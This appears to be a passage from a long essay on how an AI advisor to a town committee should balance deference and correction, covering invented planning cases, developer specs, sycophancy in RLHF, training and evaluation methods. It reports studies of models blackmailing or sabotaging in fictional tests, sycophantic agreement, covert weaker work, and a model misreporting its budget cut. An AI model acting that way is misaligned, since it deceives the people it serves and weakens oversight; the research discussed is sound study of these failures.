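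Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The instructions also describe the companies' aims. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

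### A plan in nobody's purview

Suppose a council puts an advisor on its website, and the chair of a residents' committee uses it to draft a plan. Under Anthropic's rules, the council is the operator and the chair is the user. The other committee members, the rest of the town and a village downstream are third parties. The advisor should consider their interests but doesn't act on their behalf.

The chair has no right to decide the plan alone, so respect for the user's purview gives the advisor no good reason to follow the chair. If the council and the committee disagree, both companies' rules generally favor the council. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer's instructions override a user's, and Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version. This ranking works for a shop's customer service, but it fits a public consultation badly. The council set up the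 consultation to hear what residents think, and it would learn little from an advisor that followed the council's instructions about what residents should conclude.

A better approach is to treat the decision as the group's, made through whatever procedure it has agreed on. The advisor then defers to the committee's vote, no matter who is typing to it. But a vote can't change what a drain costs or what the law requires, and the committee can't consent to a flood on the village's behalf.

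The council's power to turn off balanced coverage is also a problem. Askell and colleagues bar operators from turning the model against users' basic interests or using it to deceive them in harmful ways. OpenAI goes further in one respect by committing not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". But neither rule clearly stops a council that wants the drains from giving residents a briefing with three accurate pages about the drains and half a page about the hall. Residents who ask for a one-sided case for their own plan know what they are getting, but participants in a consultation may not. A council that turns off balanced coverage should therefore have to tell them, and preferably get their agreement first.

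There is less evidence on what the public wants from such an advisor. In Stanford's deliberative poll for Meta, participants weighed whether chatbots should draw on local or international sources, and Brazilian participants stood out for preferring local ones. A town could ask its residents the same question, because people who live by the river may disagree with a national flood manual about the cause of a flood. But someone who wants local sources can still want an advisor that argues with the committee about them.

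### A wrong cost figure

Suppose the committee in the invented town has voted for the riverside path. Its plan gives the cost as 80,000, but that covers only the first of two stages. The contractor's quote for both stages, in the same folder, is 180,000. The grant is worth 150,000.

A drafter that only follows instructions would copy the 80,000 into the application. An expert advocate that preferred the drains would probably catch the mistake, but might check the price of the drains less carefully. A mediator might leave the price vague to keep the members in agreement. An honest broker would do best, because it would check the prices of all three projects the same way and tell the members what it found.

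The advisor shouldn't quietly change the figure from 80,000 to 180,000, even though 180,000 is probably right. The quote could be out of date. More importantly, the members voted for a path that cost 80,000. If the advisor changed the price after the vote, the plan would show them supporting a project at a price they had never considered and the grant wouldn't cover. The chair needs to take the correction back to the committee.

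### A lawful plan that experts rate lower

Suppose the figures are right and the committee votes for the hall. With the milder corrections in the earlier example, where two of the scores fell to 75, the hall still wins with the residents' weights. With the engineers' weights, it gets only 33 points and the drains get 59. The hall is legal and would not make flooding worse for anyone.

Before the vote, the advisor should act as an honest broker and explain what the town would give up. Compared with the drains, the hall scores 55 points more for everyday use but 65 points less for flood damage avoided. After the vote, the advisor should act as a drafter. An expert advocate would keep arguing, and because models can out-argue coached debaters, a committee that gave in might have been worn down rather than convinced. A mediator might reopen a settled question to look for a compromise nobody asked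 for. The advisor may raise the subject again if there are new facts, but not just because it still disagrees.

The advisor then has to argue for the hall as skillfully as it would have argued for the drains. Askell and colleagues say a model should either do its best or make clear where it is not doing so, and may not pass off deliberately weaker work as its best. A committee would find such sabotage hard to detect, because the application would look complete and the town would simply not get the money.

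The advisor's objections should stay in the committee's minutes, where the council can read them. They don't belong in the application unless the form asks about flood risk. Askell and colleagues let users drop disclaimers from persuasive writing if the users know it is one-sided. If the disagreement is technical, such as over the slope of a drain, the results from Baltistan are a reason to give the engineers more say.

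### A flood wall set too low

Some committee choices put people in danger. Suppose the town is planning a flood wall, and the committee wants it low enough for people to see the river. If p is the chance that a flood comes over the wall in any one year, the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

This assumes that the risk stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. The table gives the results for three possible walls.

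| Height of wall | Chance of a flood over it in any year | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 meter | 5% | 79% |
| 1.5 meters | 2% | 45% |
| 2.0 meters | 1% | 26% |

Askell and colleagues accept that people may risk their own lives in legal ways, but they compare the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect other people. The committee would also be taking this risk for children and ground-floor tenants, most of whom did not vote on the wall. So if the law requires a two-meter wall, the advisor shouldn't write a plan that presents a one-meter wall as acceptable.

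The comparison helps less if the law leaves the height to the town, because the town then has to define "safe" for itself, as London's officials did. But the advisor should still act as an expert advocate and openly recommend the higher wall. It should give the 30-year figures, because few people would guess that a 5 percent yearly risk grows to 79 percent over 30 years. An honest broker that listed the three heights evenly could make the choice between a river view and a flooded bedroom look like a matter of taste. A drafter would just write down one meter. A mediator might do the most harm, because it would probably suggest 1.5 meters, which everyone might accept even though the town would still have almost an even chance of a flood over the wall.

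If the committee still chooses one meter after hearing all this, and the law allows it, the advisor can draft the plan. The summary should include the 79 percent figure, where the council and the tenants will see it. A qualified engineer also needs to check the figures, since the advisor could be wrong about the river.

### Costs pushed onto the next town

Suppose the bigger drains would prevent 300,000 of flood damage in the town but cause 500,000 in the village downstream. The town gains, but the two places together lose 200,000, before counting the cost of the drains.

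A drafter working for the town would leave the village out unless somebody mentioned it, and so would an expert advocate who measures flood damage only within the town. A mediator would find no dispute to resolve, because nobody who objects is in the room. An honest broker does best, provided it counts harm outside the town as well as inside it.

How much the advisor should insist depends on the harm. Askell and colleagues ask the model to consider how severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they have consented. The villagers haven't consented. But outsiders' claims aren't a veto, and almost any project has some downside for somebody outside the town. If the path brought a few more cars through the village on Sundays, mentioning it in one sentence of the plan would be enough.

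For the drains, the advisor should put the 500,000 in the plan and offer to draft a letter to the village council, but it shouldn't send the letter itself. Askell and colleagues would rather a model raise concerns or decline to continue than take drastic action alone, partly because it often doesn't know the wider situation. Here, the two councils may have agreed on compensation last year. If the committee wants the damage left out, the advisor should decline to write the section on flooding and tell the committee so, because a vague section would hide the problem from the village.

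### A chair who wants dissent left out

Suppose the committee votes six to three for the path, and the chair asks for a summary that doesn't mention the objections. Anthropic's rules on honesty are of limited help here, because Askell and colleagues apply them to the model's own sincere assertions. Whether the model should help someone else mislead a reader depends on the harm to others, here the three members who voted against the path and the council.

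A drafter would do as the chair asked. An expert advocate might keep the objections only if they supported the option it favored. An honest broker would report the vote and summarize both sides' reasons. A mediator would do slightly better because it would also ask the three members whether the summary describes their reasons correctly.

The advisor can treat its reply as a policy for everyone who might send the same request. Suppose 1,000 chairs send this one, 900 because they want a shorter document and 100 because they want to hide a split, and the advisor can't tell which is which. Refusing would insult the 900, and complying would help the 100 mislead their councils. The advisor could instead include one sentence: "The committee voted six to three, and the minority's reasons are in the annex." This barely lengthens the document for the 900 and prevents the 100 from presenting a divided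 committee as united. The numbers are invented, but the sentence is so short that the advisor should include it even if far fewer chairs were hiding something.

A chair who rejects the sentence can still send a letter in their own name. But the advisor may not be told about the three votes against, so it should ask for the vote count whenever it writes on behalf of a group.

### "Just tell us what is best"

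The members are tired of discussing drains, halls and paths, and they ask the advisor to choose. A drafter would have nothing to write yet, and a mediator would keep them talking. An honest broker could go through the three options again, but by now that would seem evasive. Askell and colleagues count deliberately vague answers as a failure of honesty. They want the model to be reticent about its opinions on subjects such as abortion, but a town's choice between three building projects is not usually that kind of question. An expert advocate would answer, but if it said only "the drains", it would also be deciding for the town how much each of its priorities matters.

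The advisor can do better by showing how the answer depends on the weights. Let w be the weight on flood damage, and divide the remaining weight equally between everyday use and upkeep. With the milder corrections, the totals are

Drainage: 75w + 35(1 − w)

Hall: 10w + 67.5(1 − w)

Path: 60w + 50(1 − w)

The drains rank first if flood damage gets more than half the weight, the path if it gets between about a quarter and half, and the hall if it gets less. The advisor can explain this in one sentence and ask the members which weighting is closest to their view.

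If they still want a recommendation, it can suggest the path and explain why. For any value of w, the path is at most 17.5 points behind the best project, while the drains can be 32.5 points behind and the hall 65. Choosing the project whose worst shortfall is smallest is cautious when people are unsure of their priorities. A member who is certain that flooding matters most should reject the advice and vote for the drains.

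This answer combines the honest broker's comparison with an expert advocate's recommendation, and the advisor should make clear which part is which. The committee should also vote on the recommendation, preferably on another evening. Residents gave the committee the job of choosing, so it can take advice but shouldn't let a model choose for it because the meeting has run late.

### Who answers for the advice?

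These cases suggest that the advisor should correct the facts openly, show the trade-offs, flag danger and harm to others, and only then draft what the group chose. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about surgeons, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through. The advisor should also keep its warnings few, because the group is likely to miss one about the wall if it is one of thirty. A reasonable test for including a warning is whether the information could change the group's choice or whether someone outside the group could get hurt.

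One serious objection is that an AI advisor has no professional accountability. An engineer who approves a wall that is too low may lose a license or face a lawsuit, and may have to meet the family whose house flooded. The advisor faces none of these consequences, so it seems wrong for it to recommend a height to people who will live behind the wall.

This is a good argument against steering, because nobody can hold the advisor responsible for a choice it has hidden in a plan. But it doesn't support simple obedience. Professionals are held accountable partly so that they will refuse to sign a dangerous plan, and an advisor that drafts whatever the committee wants removes that check. The advisor can come closest to refusing a signature by openly declining to write one section.

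A shared AI model's mistakes can also affect many towns at once. Suppose 500 towns each employ an engineer, and each engineer has a 2 percent chance of getting the height of a wall badly wrong. On average, ten towns end up with a bad wall. If all 500 instead rely on one model with a 2 percent chance of a flaw that affects every wall, the average is still ten, but there is a 98 percent chance that no town has a bad wall and a 2 percent chance that all of them do. The developer could correct such a flaw everywhere at once, but only if somebody noticed it before the towns built their walls. Askell and colleagues say a model should be cautious about acting on its own judgment partly because its errors can be duplicated across conversations.

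Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude, and operators take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. But neither kind of responsibility establishes who decided on one meter, which is what a resident with a flooded kitchen wants to know.

A town's plan can name the people who responded to each serious warning from the advisor. It might state that on May 3 the advisor warned of a 79 percent risk, on May 10 the county engineer confirmed the figure, and the committee then voted seven to two to accept the risk. Residents then know whom to ask, and the engineer and committee members are accountable in ways the advisor can't be.

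This works less well in a village without an engineer, where people may also need an advisor most. There, the advisor should explain the risks but leave the wall's height blank until someone qualified has checked it. That could delay the wall, and an impatient committee might find another tool that fills in a number. Askell and colleagues tell the model that it needn't be the last line of defense against misuse, because Anthropic and operators can have their own safeguards, but a village with nobody to check a wall has no such backup against an honest mistake.

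## How could a model be trained to defer to the right degree?

An advisor has to hold firm when it corrects a wrong price or warns about a low flood wall, and give way when it argues well for a hall it would not have chosen. Publishing an instruction to do this isn't enough, because a model's behavior also depends on what its developer rewards in training. The reward can come from individual users' ratings, a group's approval or written principles.

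### Ratings from individual users

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model to produce more replies that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference for agreement can grow during that adjustment.

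Suppose a chair writes that the flood grant will pay for the hall, which is false. At first, 30 percent of the model's replies confirm the mistake and 70 percent correct it. When raters compare a confirming reply with a correcting one, they choose the confirming one 60 percent of the time, perhaps because it is more pleasant to read. If all confirming replies get the same score, and so do all correcting ones, training changes the odds of a confirming reply like this:

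new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^β

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes the model toward high scores. With β = 1, the share of confirming replies rises from 30 to 39 percent. With β = 5, it reaches 76 percent, well above the raters' own preference for agreement.

The effect is much smaller when the model is already sure of the answer. If only 1 percent of its replies confirmed the mistake before training, the same training with β = 5 would raise the share to 7 percent. An advisor is more likely to be sure of its arithmetic than of what one town's grant covers, so training on ratings could damage its advice on local facts the most.

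The same process reduces sycophancy where raters prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

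The original evidence that people reward agreement came from ratings that Anthropic collected. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers found matching the user's views to be among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People and reward models also sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

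More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same Anthropic ratings and two other sets. In Anthropic's, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

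Who rates the replies, and on which examples, may matter more than the average preference. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The researchers did not train models on these ratings, so they can't show how much sycophancy training on each set would cause.

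Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. To do this, the developer must know which claims are false and recognize agreement, even when a reply only implies it. They also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request rates the reply. With a feedback button on a council's website, the chair who thinks the grant covers the hall would be judging whether the advisor was right to disagree.

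### Approval from the whole group

A developer could ask every member, not only the chair, to rate a draft. Suppose a six-member committee wants the riverside path and believes, as in the earlier case, that it will cost 80,000, when the real price is 180,000. The advisor writes three drafts, and the members rate each from 1 to 7. Draft A argues for the path and dismisses the hall, which two members wanted. Draft B is more balanced. Draft C is the same as B but gives the real price, and everyone rates it a little lower than B.

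| Draft | Price given | Ratings | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5.33 | 2 |
| B | 80,000 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 180,000 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the developer rewards the draft with the highest mean rating, A wins, and over many such groups the model learns to please a majority and ignore everyone else. If the developer rewards the draft with the highest minimum rating, B wins. That protects the two members who wanted the hall, but it also gives each member something close to a veto. A member who loves A could give B and C a 1, and A would then win because its lowest rating is 2.

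Draft C, the only accurate one, loses under both rules. It would also rank below B under any other rule that follows the group when it is unanimous, because all six members prefer B to C. Following a unanimous group is one of Arrow's modest conditions, and it is sensible when people are choosing what they want. It fails here because the members are partly rating a price, and their approval can't make the path cheaper. The Habermas Machine's reward model would have the same weakness, since it too predicts only what members will prefer.

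The developer could instead show members the contractor's quote before they rate anything. A and B would probably lose support once everyone could see the mistake in them, and the ratings would be closer to considered priorities. Or the developer could have someone outside the group check the figures, and give no reward to a draft with a known error, however popular it is. Only C would then earn a reward. But an outside check works only for facts that somebody can verify, and a developer training a model on thousands of imaginary towns has no real river to inspect.

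### Principles with reasons

Training on written principles makes the reward less dependent on what pleases people. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a serious fault in older Claude models. In fictional tests where a model working on its own could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases.

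The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test, but this reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers produced the most effective of these examples by temporarily instructing a model to speak up clearly against a rule it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans, which is close to what a committee needs from its advisor.

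The training that carried over best used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, a situation quite different from the test. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

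In another experiment, training the model on documents about those principles and stories of AIs behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This kind of improvement lasted through later training.

These results suggest that a developer should teach an advisor why a committee gets to choose the hall, as well as showing it examples of advisors writing up halls. But the tests involved blackmail, which is plainly wrong, rather than finer judgments, such as whether a committee that gives little weight to flooding is expressing its values or making a mistake.

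Such success is also far from routine. Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many sets of training data and recommend the ones that worked best.

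OpenAI had less success with documents. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, it trained a model on texts about AIs behaving well or badly. The effects of the bad examples tended to disappear once the model learned to reason at length, and neither set made much difference in realistic conversations. Anthropic's documents may have worked better because they described its own model's principles in detail, but the two companies also used different models and tests.

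Principles may still matter because a model can learn different lessons from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training examples after each had read documents about a different set of principles, and the models adopted different values. An advisor trained on a hundred examples of deferring to a committee could learn that a group has the right to decide, or that it should keep the client happy. Both lessons fit the examples, but they lead to different behavior when the committee's chair asks for a summary that leaves out three votes against a decision.

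### Principles from the public

Someone has to choose the principles a model learns from. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. Polis found two groups with different opinions, and the organizers kept the statements that had enough support in both.

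The resulting list had 75 principles and shared about half of its ideas with the list Anthropic's staff had written. People who tried two small models, one trained on each list, found them equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Participants rejected the statement "AI should not give advice".

The process worked less well for the question a divided town has to answer. One statement put the common good above individual preferences and rights, while another put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the organizers dropped both. A model trained on the remaining principles learns what most people already agree about. The final list, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), includes principles favoring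 replies that are as truthful as possible and that most respect human autonomy, but it doesn't rank these principles, which conflict if a committee insists on keeping its false price.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge replies instead of writing rules. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of several requests and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty and on not overstepping what the user asked for. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI decided which to adopt.

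OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it acknowledges that participants judged replies without weighing one principle against another. Neither company gave participants the briefings and discussions of a deliberative poll, so both mainly collected stated priorities. A developer could run a deliberative poll about local advisors, in which people who had served on committees discussed when they would want the advisor to object.

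Anthropic also found that a model needs relevant training examples to learn a principle. It trained both of its small models on the same requests, then realized that this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those requests. For example, a model learns little from a rule about respecting autonomy if nobody's autonomy is at stake in the requests it is trained on.

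### Pairs of cases that differ in one respect

To supply that material, a developer could use pairs of nearly identical requests that call for different behavior. The table illustrates this proposal with one possible pair for each of three features.

| What differs | The advisor should write the plan as asked | The advisor should speak up first |
|---|---|---|
| Value or fact | The committee prefers the hall because a meeting place matters more to it than flood protection | The committee prefers the hall because it thinks the hall costs less than the path, but the quotes show it costs more |
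| Safe or dangerous | The committee wants a low flood wall beside an empty meadow, to keep the view | The committee wants the same low wall beside ground-floor apartments |
| Own cost or others' cost | The new drains would sometimes flood the town's own sports field | The new drains would sometimes flood the next village's sports field |

In the last column, the advisor should speak up without refusing to help. It should correct the price, recommend a higher wall and mention the village's field in the plan. Each answer should explain why, because reasons made such a difference in Anthropic's experiments.

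A model trained only on cases where it should defer, or only on cases where it shouldn't, would learn the wrong lesson. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct. It learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. Telling a model not to be sycophantic can go wrong too. In *SWAY* (2026), such an instruction made Llama agree with users more and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree.

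The developer can discourage both habits by rewarding the model only when it handles both halves of a pair correctly. Suppose a model ignores the difference between the two cases and writes the plan without comment with probability q each time. Its chance of getting the pair right is

q(1 − q)

This is 0 for a model that always gives way or always objects, and it is never more than 25 percent. If the developer scored the cases one at a time, the same model would be right half the time for any value of q.

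The set also needs pairs that differ in evidence, so that the model learns good judgment rather than stubbornness. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still changed its answer much less often than Sonnet 5 (27 percent versus 98 percent), even when it should have. In one version of a pair, a resident could have a photograph of the blockage upstream, and in the other only a hunch. Other pairs should change only the chair's tone, so that the model learns to give an angry person the same advice.

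### Who would write and grade the pairs?

Planners and engineers know which mistakes are common and which are dangerous, but they might label too many of residents' choices as errors. They should therefore write the cases with people who have served on committees, including some who lost important votes. An engineer can grade whether the advisor got the price or the flood risk right. For cases about values, residents with opposing views should judge whether the advisor left the choice to the group. Nobody should grade replies to a request they wrote, because it may contain a mistake they still believe.

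When the graders disagree about whether a case involves a fact or a value, the developer should train the model to explain both readings and ask the committee which one it meant. The developer shouldn't settle these cases by majority vote, because that would teach the model to be confident where people aren't.

Training would need far more grading than volunteers could do, so an AI grader would probably do most of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one that treats value-based claims separately from factual ones, and it matched experts' judgments on 92.9 percent of 99 test cases. A grader's instructions would need careful checking. In another part of the study, the researchers had a model write grading rules for 20 admirable qualities, picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when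 the user is factually wrong."

The researchers then trained a small model on each set of rules and on a set that favored the opposite quality. Models trained on the original rules agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposite rules. The difference is modest, and qualities picked at random had effects in both directions. But a developer who wants an advisor to mediate could easily write a rule much like the one for social harmony.

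### How the pairs could fail

The most likely failure is that the model learns cues specific to the training cases. If every dangerous case mentions ground-floor apartments, it may object when those words appear but write up a low wall beside a school without comment. Anthropic gained little from examples that closely resembled its test, so varying the details would help, as would adding cases from outside planning, such as a school board or a housing cooperative.

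Real requests also leave things out. The pairs specify that there is a village downstream, but an actual chair may never mention it, and a model trained only on complete descriptions could learn to assume that a risk is absent if no one mentions it. Some cases should therefore put the crucial fact on page 40 of an attached report, and others should omit it, so that the right response is to ask where the water goes.

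Dividing cases into two columns also hides differences of degree. A wall that water tops once in 20 years is more dangerous than one it tops once in 100 years, and the developer has to decide where the advisor's warnings should begin. If the threshold is too low, the advisor will warn even committees that only want to put a bench near a river. The set could include series of five or six cases in which the danger and the strength of the warning rise gradually. But people in different towns accept different risks, and one shared model would apply the graders' idea of danger to all of them.

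A council could also weaken the effect of good training through how it uses the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a request increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect in a real town may differ, but a council has little reason to give its advisor a description of the chair's opinions.

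Finding a training method may not be the hardest part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy. The best methods worked on tests the agents had not used and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. If the pairs reward the wrong kind of deference, agents like these could efficiently train a model to defer in that way.

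## How could its deference be tested?

An advisor may learn only the cases it trained on, so testers need to use new ones. Nobody has yet published a test of whether a model defers to a town committee to the right degree, but several existing tests measure part of this.

### Does talking to a model work like deliberating?

*DeliberationBench* uses the deliberative poll as its standard. Hewitt and colleagues reason that people may agree on a fair process for changing minds even if they never agree on which way an AI model should move opinion. If conversations with a model shift opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, that is some evidence that the model's influence is healthy.

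The researchers took 65 proposals from four polls of Americans held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel.

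Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. Chance alone would rarely produce such a strong link for either the political questions (p = 0.02) or the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such link, so the shifts came from discussing the topic rather than from using a chatbot.

But the spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, while the polls had narrowed it by 0.13. Averages may not show this. If two committee members rate the hall 4 and 6 before talking to a model and 3 and 8 afterward, the average has risen by only half a point, but the gap between them has grown from two points to five. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed with people more readily than a neighbor with opposing views would, but they did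 not confirm this. The difference from the control group also fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). A simpler possible explanation is that people who talk to a model alone don't meet anyone from the other side.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though people liked some much more than others. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures, including accuracy and enjoyment. A town therefore can't learn how much an advisor influences residents by asking whether they enjoyed using it.

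Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to score well on the test. A model that flattered or pressured people could produce the same shift in opinion as the poll, and so score as well as one that explained the facts. A model might also lose points for informing people better than the poll did. And polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They recommend investigating a question individually when a model and a poll disagree sharply on it.

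The test has bigger gaps for a local advisor. It covers conversations with one person at a time, so it can't show what happens when a model summarizes nine people's views. It measures opinions, not drafts, so it would miss an advisor that altered the plan members send to the council without changing any member's opinion. It also requires an earlier poll on the same question. No poll exists on whether the invented town should repair its hall, and a town that held one just to score its advisor would already know its residents' considered priorities.

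### Do people's choices follow from their reasons?

Another test is whether a discussion helps people connect what they care about to what they choose. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for this purpose and validated on citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the subject and rank a few policies. Any two participants should agree about as much on the policies as they do on the statements.

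For each pair of participants, let c be the correlation between their ratings of the statements and r the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Both run from −1 (exact opposites) to 1 (identical order). The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − r| over all pairs)

Suppose two residents of the invented town have similar concerns, with c = 0.8, but their rankings of the three projects barely match, with r = 0.3, perhaps because only one of them has heard about the blockage upstream. Their score is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Two residents who disagree equally about concerns and projects, with c = r = −0.6, score a perfect 1. Because agreement alone doesn't raise the score, the index could be a good check on an advisor that people suspect of smoothing over disagreements.

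Flechtner applied it to groups of five AI models discussing 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. For comparison, a third of the 1,980 runs had no discussion. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now about a year old.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, such as respect and giving reasons (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in the index after discussion | 0.099 | 0.029 |
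| Average distance between participants' views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance after discussion | −1.21 | +0.26 to +0.37 |

The human score for quality comes from a separate European deliberative poll, and the models' gain in the index comes from runs with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. That gain is uncertain because its 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. The models' discussions resembled good deliberation, but their starting views differed much less than people's. When Flechtner gave the models personas based on real assembly members' answers, their starting views differed more than people's, but the index still didn't improve. That pilot covered only three topics and two models.

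The models' scores rose most, by about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. They fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. The bridge and begging questions are equally local, so locality doesn't explain why the bridge was easier. Flechtner's explanation is that it was clearer which concerns supported which option for the bridge. A town might therefore find an advisor more useful for choosing a bridge than for deciding whether to allow a homeless shelter.

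These experiments don't test an advisor directly, because they have five models debate each other, while a committee would do its own debating. A more useful test would be to give the questionnaire to the human members before and after they work with an advisor. Flechtner suggests something similar for the Habermas Machine, to help tell whether its users reasoned their way to common ground or only approved of the wording.

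A group can score high even if its members share a mistaken belief. For example, they could all wrongly believe that bigger drains will stop the flooding and still reason from that belief with perfect consistency.

### Can a model tell what voters want?

An advisor that drafts a plan from residents' comments has to infer their priorities. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) tested how well models do this, using 24 participatory budgets, each with 10 or 20 projects and votes from about 75 people recruited online. Three models had to choose projects without overspending. They saw the votes in one version, only each voter's age, sex and education in another, and the votes rewritten by GPT-4o as ordinary sentences in the third.

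The researchers compared the models with a standard method, which repeatedly funds the project with the most votes for its cost. The models provided 67 percent of the standard method's benefit to voters when they saw the votes, 68 percent without them and 70 percent with the sentences. Damle and Faltings conclude that models can infer preferences from a community's characteristics.

The models did no better with the votes than without them, even though the votes contained the answer. This suggests another explanation, which is that the models used the votes badly. In one run, a model stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget. The models also guessed which three quarters of the projects were most popular, and their guesses overlapped with the real results by 49 to 73 percent. Two lists of that size chosen at random would overlap by about 75 percent, so this is weak evidence that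 the models understood the voters.

In another run, a model picked five projects costing $815,825, wrote that it had cut the list to three to stay within the budget, and then returned all five. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at arithmetic, so a town shouldn't rely on these scores. But it could easily reuse the design by giving an advisor the comments from an old participatory budget without the votes, asking for a draft budget, and comparing the draft with how people voted.

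The town would first have to choose a fair standard. In the earlier example with 60 road supporters and 40 park supporters, the standard method would fund ten roads. A draft with six roads and four parks would score only 87 percent, though many people would consider it the better budget.

### Measuring silent steering

None of these tests measures how far a draft has moved from what residents asked for toward what the model would have written anyway, but a simple comparison could. Suppose residents want 60 percent of the town's maintenance budget to go to places they use every week. A tester asks the advisor for a budget without telling it what residents want, and it gives those places 30 percent. The tester then tells it the residents' priorities and asks again, and it gives those places 50 percent. The second budget is a third of the way from the residents' 60 percent to the advisor's original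 30 percent.

Let p be the share residents want, m the share in the model's unprompted draft and d the share in its actual draft. Then

s = (p − d) / (p − m) = (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.3) = 1/3

If s is 0, the draft gives residents exactly what they asked for. If s is 1, telling the advisor their priorities made no difference. Rearranging the formula gives d = (1 − s)p + sm, so the draft in this example is two thirds residents' wishes and one third the model's default. A negative s means the draft went further from the default than residents wanted.

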